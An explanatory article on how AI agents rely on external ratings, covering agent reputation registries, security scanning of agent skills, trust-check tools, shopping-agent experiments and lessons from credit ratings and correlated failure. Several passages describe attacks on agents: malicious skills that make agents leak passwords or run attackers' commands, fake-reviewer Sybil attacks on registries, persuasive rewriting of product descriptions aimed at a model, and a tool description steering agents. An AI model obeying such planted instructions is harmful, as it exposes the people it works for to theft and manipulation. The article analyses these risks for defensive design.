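# AI agents and mechanical reliance on external safety and risk ratings

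## What ratings are and how AI agents use them

A rating is a grade or number that a third party assigns to something to summarise how safe or reliable it is. Investors have used ratings of borrowers for more than a century, and AI agents can now consult ratings too. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making payments or installing programs, without a person approving each one. The ratings available to agents cover other agents as well as the add-ons and services that agents connect to. Many parties can share one rating, which makes it useful but also means that a wrong or manipulated rating can mislead all of them at once.

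*ERC-8004* (Antoine, 2026), a post for the blockchain-explorer company Ethernal, gives the example of an automated pipeline that hires specialised agents. The pipeline needs to assign a $15,000 security review of a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain and often holds money), and it has found a candidate that its operator has never dealt with. The candidate's record shows 340 pieces of feedback and a 97% success rate. Antoine uses the example to ask how those numbers got into the record.

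The 97 is the rating, and the candidate is the rated party. The rater is the outside scoring service that turned 340 pieces of feedback into a 97, not the clients who wrote the feedback. The relying party is the hiring agent, together with the operator whose money it spends. The operator's code or instructions contain a rule such as "hire only if the success rate is at least 95%". That rule is a gate, and 95% is its threshold.

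The rater sets the score of 97 and the operator sets the threshold of 95, and the two choices need not be closely related. An operator might set the threshold at 80 for a $20 translation and at 99 for the contract review, so a candidate rated 97 would get the first job but not the second. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, makes this distinction in its definitions. It defines reputation as the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegating party sets for the task at hand.

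### Why ratings exist

The hiring agent could test the candidate itself, but sharing one test can be cheaper and more accurate. Suppose 1,000 agents are considering the same candidate. If each does a quick $20 check that catches half of bad candidates, they spend $20,000 in total. If they share the result of one thorough test that catches 95%, they spend $2,000 in total, or $2 each. These figures are invented, but sharing saves money wherever an assessment costs real money to make and almost nothing to copy. The benefit depends on the rater actually doing the thorough test, and when that test misses something, all 1,000 agents get the same wrong result.

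Jennifer Tang of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, makes a similar argument about people. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), she says that leaving individual consumers to judge whether to use a model is not sustainable. She expects more durable guidance to come from third-party evaluators and similar bodies, and notes that existing aids, such as technical evaluations and the documentation developers publish with their models, are still quite technical.

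### Feedback in an open registry

The candidate's 340 pieces of feedback sit in a public registry that follows ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), first published in August 2025, was meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess one another without a prior relationship or an intermediary platform. The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By 13 May, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The dashboard company ASPERN, which covers more blockchains, showed about 2.36 million registrations at the start of December. Registrations greatly overstate the number of working agents. In the May data, only 3% to 15% of entries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description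 file with at least one live service address.

One of the standard's three parts, the Identity Registry, gives each agent a number, a token that proves ownership, and a link to a file listing the agent's name and the addresses where other software can reach it. An owner can sell the token. Because feedback is attached to the agent's number, the buyer also gets the agent's feedback history.

Clients record feedback in the Reputation Registry as a number, a count of decimal places and up to two free-text tags for what the number measures. For example, 972 with one decimal place and the tag "successRate" means a success rate of 97.2%. The client can also link to a fuller file kept elsewhere, and the registry publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of that file so that readers can detect later changes. The registry rejects feedback from the agent's owner or operators. Clients can revoke their feedback,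 but revoked entries stay visible.

Through the Validation Registry, an agent can ask a named, independent validator to check a piece of work, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might re-run the job with money at stake, supply a cryptographic proof, or rely on a protected area of a chip that signs a statement of which software ran there. Antoine describes a payment contract that could withhold the fee until the score passes a set level, so the contract's code would enforce the threshold. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of the Validation Registry on the three blockchains by 13 May 2026, so the registries then offered agents little besides client feedback.

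None of the three publishes an official score. The contract can return a count and a simple average, and a caller can restrict these to chosen reviewers or tags. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an earlier text of the specification, leaves more complex scoring to outside services. It also warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, in which one party secretly controls many accounts that pose as independent reviewers. Xiong and colleagues flagged more than half of the reviewers on each blockchain for coordinated behaviour of this kind. The designers avoided an official score partly because any single body that computed it would control who gets hired.

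The hiring agent's "97%" is therefore one service's interpretation of the record. Suppose 330 of the 340 entries report success, which gives 97%, but 300 of those 330 come from accounts that never reviewed any other agent. A second service that ignores such accounts has 40 entries left, 30 of them favourable, and publishes 75%. Both calculations are correct, so whether the candidate meets a threshold of 95% and gets the $15,000 job depends on which service the operator subscribes to.

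Several parties are trying to supply the missing single score. The infrastructure company Quicknode shows a composite score for each agent, a weighted average of four sub-scores for feedback, validation, resistance to fake reviewers and reliability. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, another proposed standard, adds a uniform risk score from 0 to 100. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* is a draft method for merging reputation data from many sources, with every input and weight public so that anyone can recompute the result. Agents that use an open registry with no official score therefore still depend on a rater, but they can choose which one.

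### Security verdicts on agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The agent follows the instructions with its own privileges, so a malicious skill can make it leak passwords or run an attacker's commands. Public hubs distribute skills much as app stores distribute apps. In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign that had spread hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, the hub for the AI agent OpenClaw.

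*Malicious ClawHub Skills* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that ClawHub began sending every skill to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that month. A language model analyses the whole package and returns a verdict. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to those judged suspicious and blocks downloads of those judged malicious. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill becomes malicious.

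The arrangement has since gained more layers. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes three scanners whose output feeds a further review by a language model, which issues the final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The scanners often disagree. In a snapshot of 67,453 skills from 31 May 2026, 206 had a malicious verdict and 25,504 had a suspicious one.

More than a third of the catalogue is under suspicion, so it matters which releases the install command blocks. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the grades that users see, which run from "Pass" through "Review" and "Warn" to "Malicious", and cautions that an audit is no guarantee. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the install command refuses malicious or blocked releases of skills from the general community. If a release is marked for review, the command prints a link to the audit and continues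 installing. Official publishers bypass the check. A person may read the link, but an agent that runs the command unattended has to be set up to act on it. Operators can also add their own install policy, which can stop an unattended installation on a warning alone.

Some scanners give a number and leave the threshold to others. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that ClawHub also runs, starts from 100 and subtracts a penalty for each problem it finds. It gives no final verdict, so to measure its accuracy, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, counted a skill as blocked if it scored 60 or below. A single high-severity finding or two medium ones can lower a score to that level. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, does give a recommendation, and in their data it advised against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's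 skills. ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advice to its own reviewing system. If it had automatically blocked every skill that SkillSpector advised against, nearly half its catalogue would have been unavailable.

Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* describes audits by three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, covering more than 60,000 skills on Vercel's hub. The hub removes skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard, but their pages remain available by direct link, with a warning. The installer also shows the audit results and risk levels before it adds a skill. Snyk says that each installation of a new skill triggers a call to its scanner, and Gen sorts skills into four classes from "Safe" to "Critical Risk". An agent that finds skills through the hub's search won't see the hidden ones, so the ratings limit its choices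 before it checks any scores. Other hubs, including SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, run no scanner.

### Trust-check services

A third kind of rater assesses whether a particular agent is trustworthy, either for a fee or for free. One such rater, Hlido, offers its ratings through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call outside tools. Its main tool takes an agent's name or web address and returns a score from 0 to 100, one of four tiers from "VITAL" down to "FLATLINE", a one-line verdict and any known incidents. If Hlido has never reviewed the agent, the tool returns "no_review_found", and the caller can request an audit, which takes about a day.

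Under MCP, every tool carries a description, which the agent's model reads when deciding which tool to use. In the description of its trust check, Hlido tells agents to "Call this FIRST", before delegating to another agent, installing it or relying on it. The rater is therefore advising agents to consult it, in text they will read as guidance on how to work. The advice may well be sound, but an operator who never looks at tool descriptions would not know that the agent had received it.

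Hlido also sells programmers a Python package that adds the check to two popular frameworks for building agents, and an add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub that holds back a software change when the score or tier is too low. The company publishes its method and evidence but keeps the exact scoring weights private for now, so outsiders cannot recompute a score. This shows what Hlido offers, but not how many agents call the service or what they do with the answer.

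### Reputation as a filter on hiring

Tomašev and colleagues propose a larger role for scores than any of these services has yet given them. In their framework, reputation first filters the candidates for a task, then determines how much freedom the chosen agent gets. A low-trust agent works under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation works with little intervention. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks if its reputation score exceeds a threshold. If the score suddenly dropped, the system would immediately cancel access for that agent and for every agent further down the delegation chain.

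The paper acknowledges some problems with this approach, including that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs. It suggests replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for specific skills. For high-stakes work such as healthcare, it recommends granting access task by task, with human approval where appropriate. The paper presents a design and reports no experiments, so it shows where researchers at a leading laboratory think delegation should go but provides little evidence of how agents behave today.

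### Credit ratings

Finance has used ratings for far longer than AI agents have, and it provides most of the evidence about what happens when many parties follow the same rating. A credit rating agency is a firm that rates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts or a bond is to be repaid. The borrower usually pays for the rating. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the market.

S&P and Fitch grade from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. From AA to CCC, S&P adds a plus or minus to mark stronger and weaker ratings within each letter grade. Each step on the resulting scale is called a notch, so a fall from BBB to BBB-minus is one notch. Moody's uses slightly different symbols for the same scale. BBB-minus, the tenth grade from the top, is the lowest that counts as investment grade. Everything from BB-plus down is speculative grade, also called high yield or junk.

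The grades rank borrowers without giving a probability of default, but default rates rise steeply as grades fall. In S&P's long-run data, roughly 0.15% of companies rated BBB default within a year, compared with about 0.6% of those rated BB, about 3% of those rated B and more than a quarter of those rated CCC or lower. The investment-grade line matters because many rules refer to it, not because borrowers' finances change abruptly there.

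John Moody began publishing grades for American railroad bonds in 1909 as information that investors could use or ignore. Regulators later wrote such grades into their rules because they wanted banks to hold sound bonds but could not assess thousands of bonds themselves. In 1936 the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred those banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that brokers must hold to grades from agencies it recognised. Under the standard method of Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, a bank needed capital worth 8% of each loan to a company, multiplied by a weight that depended on the company's rating.

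| S&P and Fitch grade | Moody's equivalent | Investment grade? | Basel II weight | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA-minus | Aaa to Aa3 | Yes | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A-plus to A-minus | A1 to A3 | Yes | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB-plus to BBB-minus | Baa1 to Baa3 | Yes | 100% | $8 million |
| BB-plus to BB-minus | Ba1 to Ba3 | No | 100% | $8 million |
| Below BB-minus | Below Ba3 | No | 150% | $12 million |

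Private contracts came to use the grades in the same way. A pension fund's mandate may allow its manager to hold only investment-grade bonds. Some bonds pay more interest if the borrower's rating falls, and a derivatives contract may require a firm to hand over more collateral if its rating falls below a set grade. Under clauses like these, the downgrade alone triggers the extra interest or collateral, and neither side has to reassess the firm.

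## What makes reliance on a rating mechanical

Mechanical reliance means acting on a rating alone, so that no other available evidence about the rated party could change the decision. A derivatives contract that requires more collateral after a downgrade does so even if everyone at both firms thinks the rating agency made a mistake. An AI agent with the rule "hire only if the success rate is at least 95%" likewise hires a candidate rated 97% even if a quick search would turn up a report, posted that morning, that the candidate had emptied a client's account.

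A relying party's decision can be written as a function f(s, t, e), where s is the score, t is the task together with the relying party's own circumstances, and e is everything else the relying party knows or could readily find out about the rated party. Reliance is mechanical when f(s, t, e) = f(s, t, e′) for every possible e and e′. If the score, the task and the circumstances stay the same, no other evidence changes the action. The action may still depend on the task, so an operator who sets a higher threshold for a contract review than for a translation can still rely on the score mechanically for both.

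A single decision seldom shows whether an agent weighs other evidence or relies on the score alone. Most candidates rated 97 are probably fine, so both kinds of agent will usually hire the same ones. Their decisions differ only when the other evidence conflicts with the score, so an operator who wants to know which kind of agent it has must create such a conflict or wait for one.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, uses the term "mechanistic reliance". *Mechanistic references to credit ratings in the ESAs' guidelines and recommendations* (2014), a report by the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities (EBA, EIOPA and ESMA), defines reliance as mechanistic when an action or omission follows from a rating-based rule "without any discretion". A fund manager who is free to depart from a rating but never would has discretion, so her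 reliance is not mechanistic in the EU's sense. It is still mechanical, because she would follow the rating whatever she learned.

### What mechanical reliance is not

An agent can use a rating as one input among several. Suppose 2% of candidates rated 97 are dishonest, and reports of theft are 100 times as common for dishonest candidates as for honest ones. When the agent finds such a report, the odds of dishonesty rise from 2:98 to 200:98, a probability of about 67%. An agent that uses the rating this way now turns the candidate down.

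An agent that uses several inputs can still rely on a score mechanically, because the weights can keep the other inputs from changing the decision. For example, an agent might add 0.9 times the score to 0.1 times the result of its own test, both out of 100, and hire at 85 or above. A candidate with a score of 95 gets 85.5 points from the score alone, so it passes even with zero on the agent's test. A candidate with a score of 83 fails even with full marks on the test. The test can change the outcome only for scores between about 83.3 and 94.4, so outside that range the agent relies on the score mechanically.

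Hard-wiring means writing a rating threshold into a law, contract or program so that it applies automatically. This usually produces mechanical reliance, but a hard-wired threshold can instead trigger a new assessment. EU guidelines on money market funds, which hold short-term debt, used to bar managers from treating an instrument as high quality unless every recognised agency that had rated it gave it one of the two highest short-term grades. The revision set out by EBA, EIOPA and ESMA keeps this threshold, but a downgrade below it only obliges the manager to reassess the instrument, and the manager may then keep it. Reliance can also be mechanical without hard-wiring, as when a model has learned always to pick the highest star rating.

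Agents are usually right to apply a rigid rule when checking identity. If a payment request lacks the supplier's valid signature, no other evidence should persuade an agent to pay it automatically. A signature shows which key signed the request, whereas a rating estimates conduct, and further evidence can improve that estimate. As Xiong and colleagues point out, web certificates authenticate domains, not conduct. An agent that treats a verified name as a sign of good behaviour is using the certificate as a rating, and a poor one, because a fraudster can get a valid certificate for any domain they own.

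Automation bias is the psychological tendency of people to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence in front of them. It varies with the person and the situation. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) cites research showing that people's reliance depends on how much effort a check takes. Automation bias can lead to mechanical reliance, but either can occur without the other. If a pension fund manager thinks a downgrade is wrong but sells the bond because the mandate requires it, the fund is relying on the rating mechanically even though the manager shows no automation bias.

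### Hard cases

Suppose an agent writes a page of reasons for every hire, covering price, past work and client comments, and its choice always matches the rating. Neither the reasons nor the match shows whether it relies on the rating mechanically. A model can write a plausible justification for a choice it made on other grounds, and the other evidence may have agreed with the rating each time. An experimenter can test for mechanical reliance by changing the rating while keeping the other evidence the same, then keeping the rating the same while making the other evidence damning. If the decision changes only with the rating, the reliance is mechanical.

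An agent can run checks, or write out its reasons, and still rely on a rating mechanically. Chu and Huang tested seven models in 324 simulated collaborations with unreliable partners, in which the instructions stated how partners behaved and what each action cost. In 74 of these scenarios, a model could pay to test a partner before going ahead. Across the seven models, 108 of the tests they bought were not worth the price, and 61 of those could not have saved anything even if they had been free, because no result would have changed the best next step. An agent that pays for a check like that on a highly rated candidate, and hires it whatever the result, relies on the score as much as if it had not checked.

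An agent with a threshold of 95 might look further only at candidates who score between 92 and 98. It would then rely mechanically only on scores outside that band. Checking the band makes sense if errors in the score are small, since a small error can change the decision only near the threshold. It also softens the cliff effect, the abrupt change in behaviour when a score crosses a threshold. But it doesn't protect against forgery, because a cheat who can fake reviews will aim for 99 and avoid the check.

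The last case is an agent whose operator forbids exceptions. The agent finds the theft report, concludes that the candidate is dishonest, and hires it anyway. This is mechanical reliance because the agent weighed the evidence but could not act on it. The fault lies in the operator's arrangement, not the model. If the agent can pass the report to a person who has the power and time to stop the payment and is willing to do so, the arrangement as a whole is no longer mechanical.

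Some rules forbid departing from a rating in only one direction. EU capital rules let a bank apply a higher risk weight than a rating calls for, but not a lower one, and EBA, EIOPA and ESMA concluded that the framework was still mechanistic "at least to a certain extent". Similarly, an agent that may refuse a candidate rated 97 but may not hire one rated 94 relies on the rating mechanically when it refuses candidates below the cutoff, but not when it hires those above it.

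### The case for relying on the score alone

There is a reasonable argument for mechanical reliance. A hiring agent should follow the score and ignore other evidence if the rater knows more about the candidate than the agent does, the agent's own checks would use more resources than they saved, and a fixed rule is harder for a dishonest candidate to talk the agent out of.

The rater often knows more than the agent, especially if it has run one thorough test on behalf of many agents. But relying on the score alone is justified only if the score already contains everything the agent could learn. A rater that tested the candidate last month cannot have included this morning's theft report, so the best estimate uses both the score and the report. Scores also lose detail. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional? (2026)* points out that one overall trust score treats an agent as equally reliable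 at every task, which is false for specialised agents, and proposes a separate score for each skill.

It is sometimes doubtful that the rater knows more than the agent relying on it. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a sample of 5,000 active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A language model graded about three comments from each, and the average grade had almost no correlation with the agent's upvotes (0.03). The model's grades are also ratings, so the result shows that two signals of quality disagree but not which is right. An agent that followed only one of them would not know they disagreed.

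Whether an agent's own check is worth the money depends on the stakes. The check is worth running when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that a candidate with a given score is bad, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss from hiring a bad candidate, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 2% of candidates with that score are bad and a $20 check catches half of them. The expected saving is 20 cents on a $20 translation, so the agent should skip the check, but $150 on the $15,000 contract review, so it should run it. These figures count only the fee as the loss, and a bad security review could cost far more than its fee.

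Agents do not reliably make this calculation, which is a point in favour of a fixed rule. Chu and Huang offered a test in 74 scenarios, and skipping it was the better choice in 32. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of those 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. But testing was the better choice in the other 42, so a rule of never checking would have been wrong more often than right. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios. Current models can therefore judge when to check, at least when they are told the probabilities and costs, which does not happen in real marketplaces.

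The remaining premise concerns persuasion. An agent that weighs evidence about a candidate has to read it, and much of it comes from the candidate. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had one AI model rewrite a product's description to appeal to another model that was shopping, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. A gate whose only input is a number can't be influenced by how the description is worded.

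An agent that considers only a rating can't be swayed by a candidate's false description, but it also misses true warnings, and a dishonest candidate can manipulate the rating instead. An operator can keep much of the protection with a one-way rule under which other evidence may lead the agent to refuse a candidate above the threshold but never to accept one below it. A candidate below the threshold then can't talk its way into being accepted, although a rival could still plant false reports to have a candidate refused.

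Another advantage of a fixed rule is that the agent uses the score. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents formed accurate trust scores for the other parties over repeated negotiations, but without guidance they did not get significantly better results than agents that used no trust scores. This favours telling agents what to do with a score, but it does not require them to rely on the score alone.

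### What shopping agents do with ratings and endorsements

The most detailed measurements of how AI agents respond to ratings come from simulated shops. The August 2025 study by Allouah and colleagues, which also tested the rewritten descriptions, showed agents a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four. It covered eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 scenarios in each. In every scenario, the software shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, star ratings and review counts, and gave some products a badge at random, such as "Overall Pick" or "Sponsored". The researchers told the agent to choose something that would suit a typical person.

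Because the badges were random, "Overall Pick" carried no information about quality in this experiment, and any difference it made came from the badge itself. The agents had no way of knowing this, and on a real site the badge might mean something. The table shows the badge's effect on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last column gives the badge's equivalent in stars, calculated by dividing its effect by the effect of one star in the same fitted model.

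| Model | Chosen with "Overall Pick" | Chosen with 0.1 more stars | Price rise the badge offsets | Badge's worth in stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 15.4% | 92% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 20.3% | 65% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 16.0% | 138% | 0.35 |

The endorsement badge let a seller almost double the price without losing sales. The agents were not relying on it mechanically, however, since a rival with no badge and a rating 0.1 to 0.35 stars higher would do equally well. They did not follow ratings mechanically either. When one listing had 0.1 more stars than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it about 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. A prompt to ignore position and prioritise price greatly reduced the premium for the badge. A "Sponsored" label made every model slightly less likely to choose a product.

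*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports a stronger response to ratings, the closest of the shopping results to mechanical reliance. In more than 80,000 trials, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points for 14 of 17 models. The paper calls ratings "nearly decisive" for agents and adds that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective quality.

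But a high selection rate can exaggerate how much a signal matters. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered agents two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the agent chose it only half the time. The premium at that point measures, in price terms, how much the sentence matters. The audit covered 113,472 trials, seven models and two kinds of product, headphones and coffee machines. They also switched the order of the products and which one carried the sentence.

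When prices were equal, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the product with a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen it in all 144 trials. It also chose the product with a neutral factual sentence in nearly all trials. But it stopped choosing the product with the neutral sentence at a premium of about 2%, and the one with the popularity claim at about 13%. Six of the sentences and framings led the agent to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the premium at which it switched ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An agent that always chooses the endorsed product at equal prices may therefore be using the endorsement as little more than a tie-breaker.

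The sentence closest to a third-party rating was "Recommended by audio experts", which names no expert and gives no evidence. For headphones, it was worth 19.8% of the price in GPT-4o's choices but only 1.6% in Claude Sonnet's, partly because Claude Sonnet switches away from higher-priced products more readily. Relevance also mattered. For a coffee machine, the same sentence was worth only 1.9% in GPT-4o's choices, while a version that referred to the right kind of expert was worth 21.6%.

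These experiments are clean but artificial. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of products in each category, and their estimates for strong claims moved by up to about eight points when they reworded the task. The models in both studies are also older than those that agents now run on. More importantly for the definition, none of the three papers reports giving an agent direct evidence that a rating was false. The papers show that agents trade ratings off against price, and badges against stars, but not whether agents would drop a highly rated product on learning that its reviews were fake.

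### The dispute over the credit score of 620

The evidence on how score thresholds affect real decisions comes from finance and concerns human lenders and investors. A FICO score summarises an American borrower's credit history, and nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers who scored below 620.

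A lender can keep a mortgage or sell it to be pooled with others into securities for investors, a process called securitisation. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, argued that investors in riskier "subprime" loans had adopted a credit score of 620 as a rule of thumb, so a loan at 621 was easier to sell than one at 619. Investors saw the score and the loan terms but not what a loan officer can find out, such as how stable a borrower's income is likely to be. A lender who expected to sell the loan therefore had less reason to gather that information. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are nearly identical, so any difference in how their loans performed should reflect how carefully lenders screened them.

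Keys and colleagues tested this on more than a million home-purchase loans made from 2001 to 2006. Among loans for which the borrower had given little or no proof of income or assets, the number of securitised loans was about 110% higher just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. Borrowers just above the cutoff defaulted within two years 10% to 25% more often, although their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. The difference was 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average of about 5%. Interest rates and deposits did not jump at the cutoff. For loans with full documentation, where the cutoff was 600, the number of securitised loans doubled but defaults did not change significantly. That fits the theory, because lenders had less soft information to neglect on those loans.

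In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), Bubb and Kaufman accepted that lenders looked less carefully at borrowers above a credit score of 620 but gave a different reason. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one from 620 to 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Underwriting software then incorporated these cutoffs. In this account, lenders treated 620 as a cutoff because they were instructed to, whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

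Their model shows why such a rule can make sense even for a lender who keeps every loan. Suppose a detailed review costs a fixed amount c for each dollar lent and identifies a future defaulter with probability s. A review is worth its cost only if the borrower's chance of repaying is below 1 − c/s. The lender rejects the worst applicants, reviews those in the middle and accepts the best without review. Defaults jump at the upper cutoff because reviews remove some bad borrowers just below it and none just above it. So a jump in defaults does not by itself show that the lender was careless.

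The two explanations predict different changes in the share of loans sold at the 620 cutoff. Keys and colleagues could not measure that share because their database contained only securitised loans. Bubb and Kaufman's database also included loans that lenders had kept. For loans made from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%. They counted a loan as in default if it was at least 61 days late at any time in three years. The share of loans sold fell by 0.6 points at the same cutoff, whereas the original theory predicts a clear rise. Lenders also kept using the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for securitised mortgages had shut down.

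Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, answered with data on both securitised and bank-held loans. They maintained that securitisation had affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman object to this narrower claim because lenders decide how much documentation to require, so selecting low-documentation loans means selecting loans by how carefully the lender screened them, which is what is being studied. Bubb and Kaufman's own low-documentation sample showed no rise in the share sold. In the published version of their paper, they concluded that credit score cutoffs cannot show whether securitisation made lenders careless.

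Their evidence makes the jump at 620 a weak basis for blaming investors who relied on the score, but it does not show that such reliance was harmless. Both sides agree that lenders examined borrowers less closely above the cutoff. This matters because the definition of mechanical reliance refers to the evidence available. An investor who wanted to look beyond a borrower's score of 621 would often have found little, because the lender had never collected more information.

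## How a shared rating makes many agents fail together

An investor who saw only a credit score of 621 could not notice a mistake in it, and neither could anyone else who relied on that score alone. If the score is wrong, they can all make the same mistake at the same time, which is called correlated failure. Sharing a score does not necessarily make any one agent more likely to be wrong, but it makes agents more likely to be wrong together.

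### The arithmetic of shared errors

If 1,000 agents each have a 2% chance of wrongly accepting the same dishonest supplier, 20 will accept it on average, whether they run separate checks or share one score. If their errors are independent, the number that accept it has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), which is about 4.4, so it will almost always lie between 7 and 33. If they all obey one score, there is a 98% chance that none accept the supplier and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do. The standard deviation is then 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 140.

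Most groups of agents will fall somewhere in between. Let N be the number of agents, p each agent's chance of error, and r the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If the errors were independent, the variance would be Np(1 − p). Correlation adds r × p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents, which gives the rest of the formula. With r = 0.1, the variance is 19.6 × 100.9, or about 1,978, and the standard deviation is about 44.

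Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation of the number of agents that fail ten times as large as it is for independent errors, because 1,000 agents form so many pairs. The average correlation is about 0.1 if 316 of the agents obey a shared score and the other 684 run their own checks, all with the same 2% error rate. When the shared score is right, about 14 agents accept the supplier. When it is wrong, about 330 do. Adding more agents does not reduce this variation much. With r = 0.1, the percentage of agents that fail varies as much among 1,000 agents as it would among 10 independent ones.

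A single operator faces a 2% risk whether or not the agents share a score, so the correlation matters mainly to whoever bears the total loss. Suppose an insurer covers all 1,000 agents and keeps enough money to pay 50 claims. The chance of more than 50 claims is less than one in ten million if the errors are independent, but 2% if the agents share one score.

Sharing a rating also makes its error rate harder to see. When many agents run separate checks, a single dishonest supplier is enough to reveal that roughly 2% of checks fail. A shared score with the same error rate has a 55% chance of catching 30 dishonest suppliers in a row, so a clean record over 30 cases is only weak evidence that the error rate is zero rather than 2%.

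Agents that use different scores can still fail together if the raters learned from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, define joint failure as every model in a set misclassifying the same case. If three independent models each have a 2% chance of misclassifying a case, the chance that all three do is only 8 in a million. But if a legitimate type of supplier makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a training sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Every model trained on such a sample may then reject that type of supplier. Retraining on the same sample with fresh randomness does not fix this, because the sample still has no examples of the type. A sample of 5,000 reduces the chance of missing them all to 0.7%.

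### A more accurate shared score can leave everyone worse off

The discussion so far has assumed that the shared score is no more accurate than the agents' own checks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even when it is more accurate and nothing unusual goes wrong. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop.

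In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on the ranking it uses.

In an invented example of the harm, two hiring agents choose among three candidates worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. Both follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which each wrongly ordered pair divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one. The table gives the average value of the candidate an agent hires.

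| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses its own ranking | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Agent uses the shared ranking | 0.641 | 0.619 |

Each agent gets a better candidate with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 0.619, slightly less than the 0.621 it would have averaged if both had kept their own rankings.

Switching from private rankings to a shared one raises the average value of the first agent's hire from 0.714 to 0.739. The second agent loses slightly more than the first gains, as the average value of its hire falls from 0.527 to 0.500, no better than a random pick from the three candidates. It now has to take the runner-up from the list its rival just used, whereas a fresh ranking can correct mistakes in the rival's.

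Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of private accuracy, there is some more accurate shared ranking that both firms would adopt even though both would be better off if neither did. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each must be worth more on average than the runner-up on the same list. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

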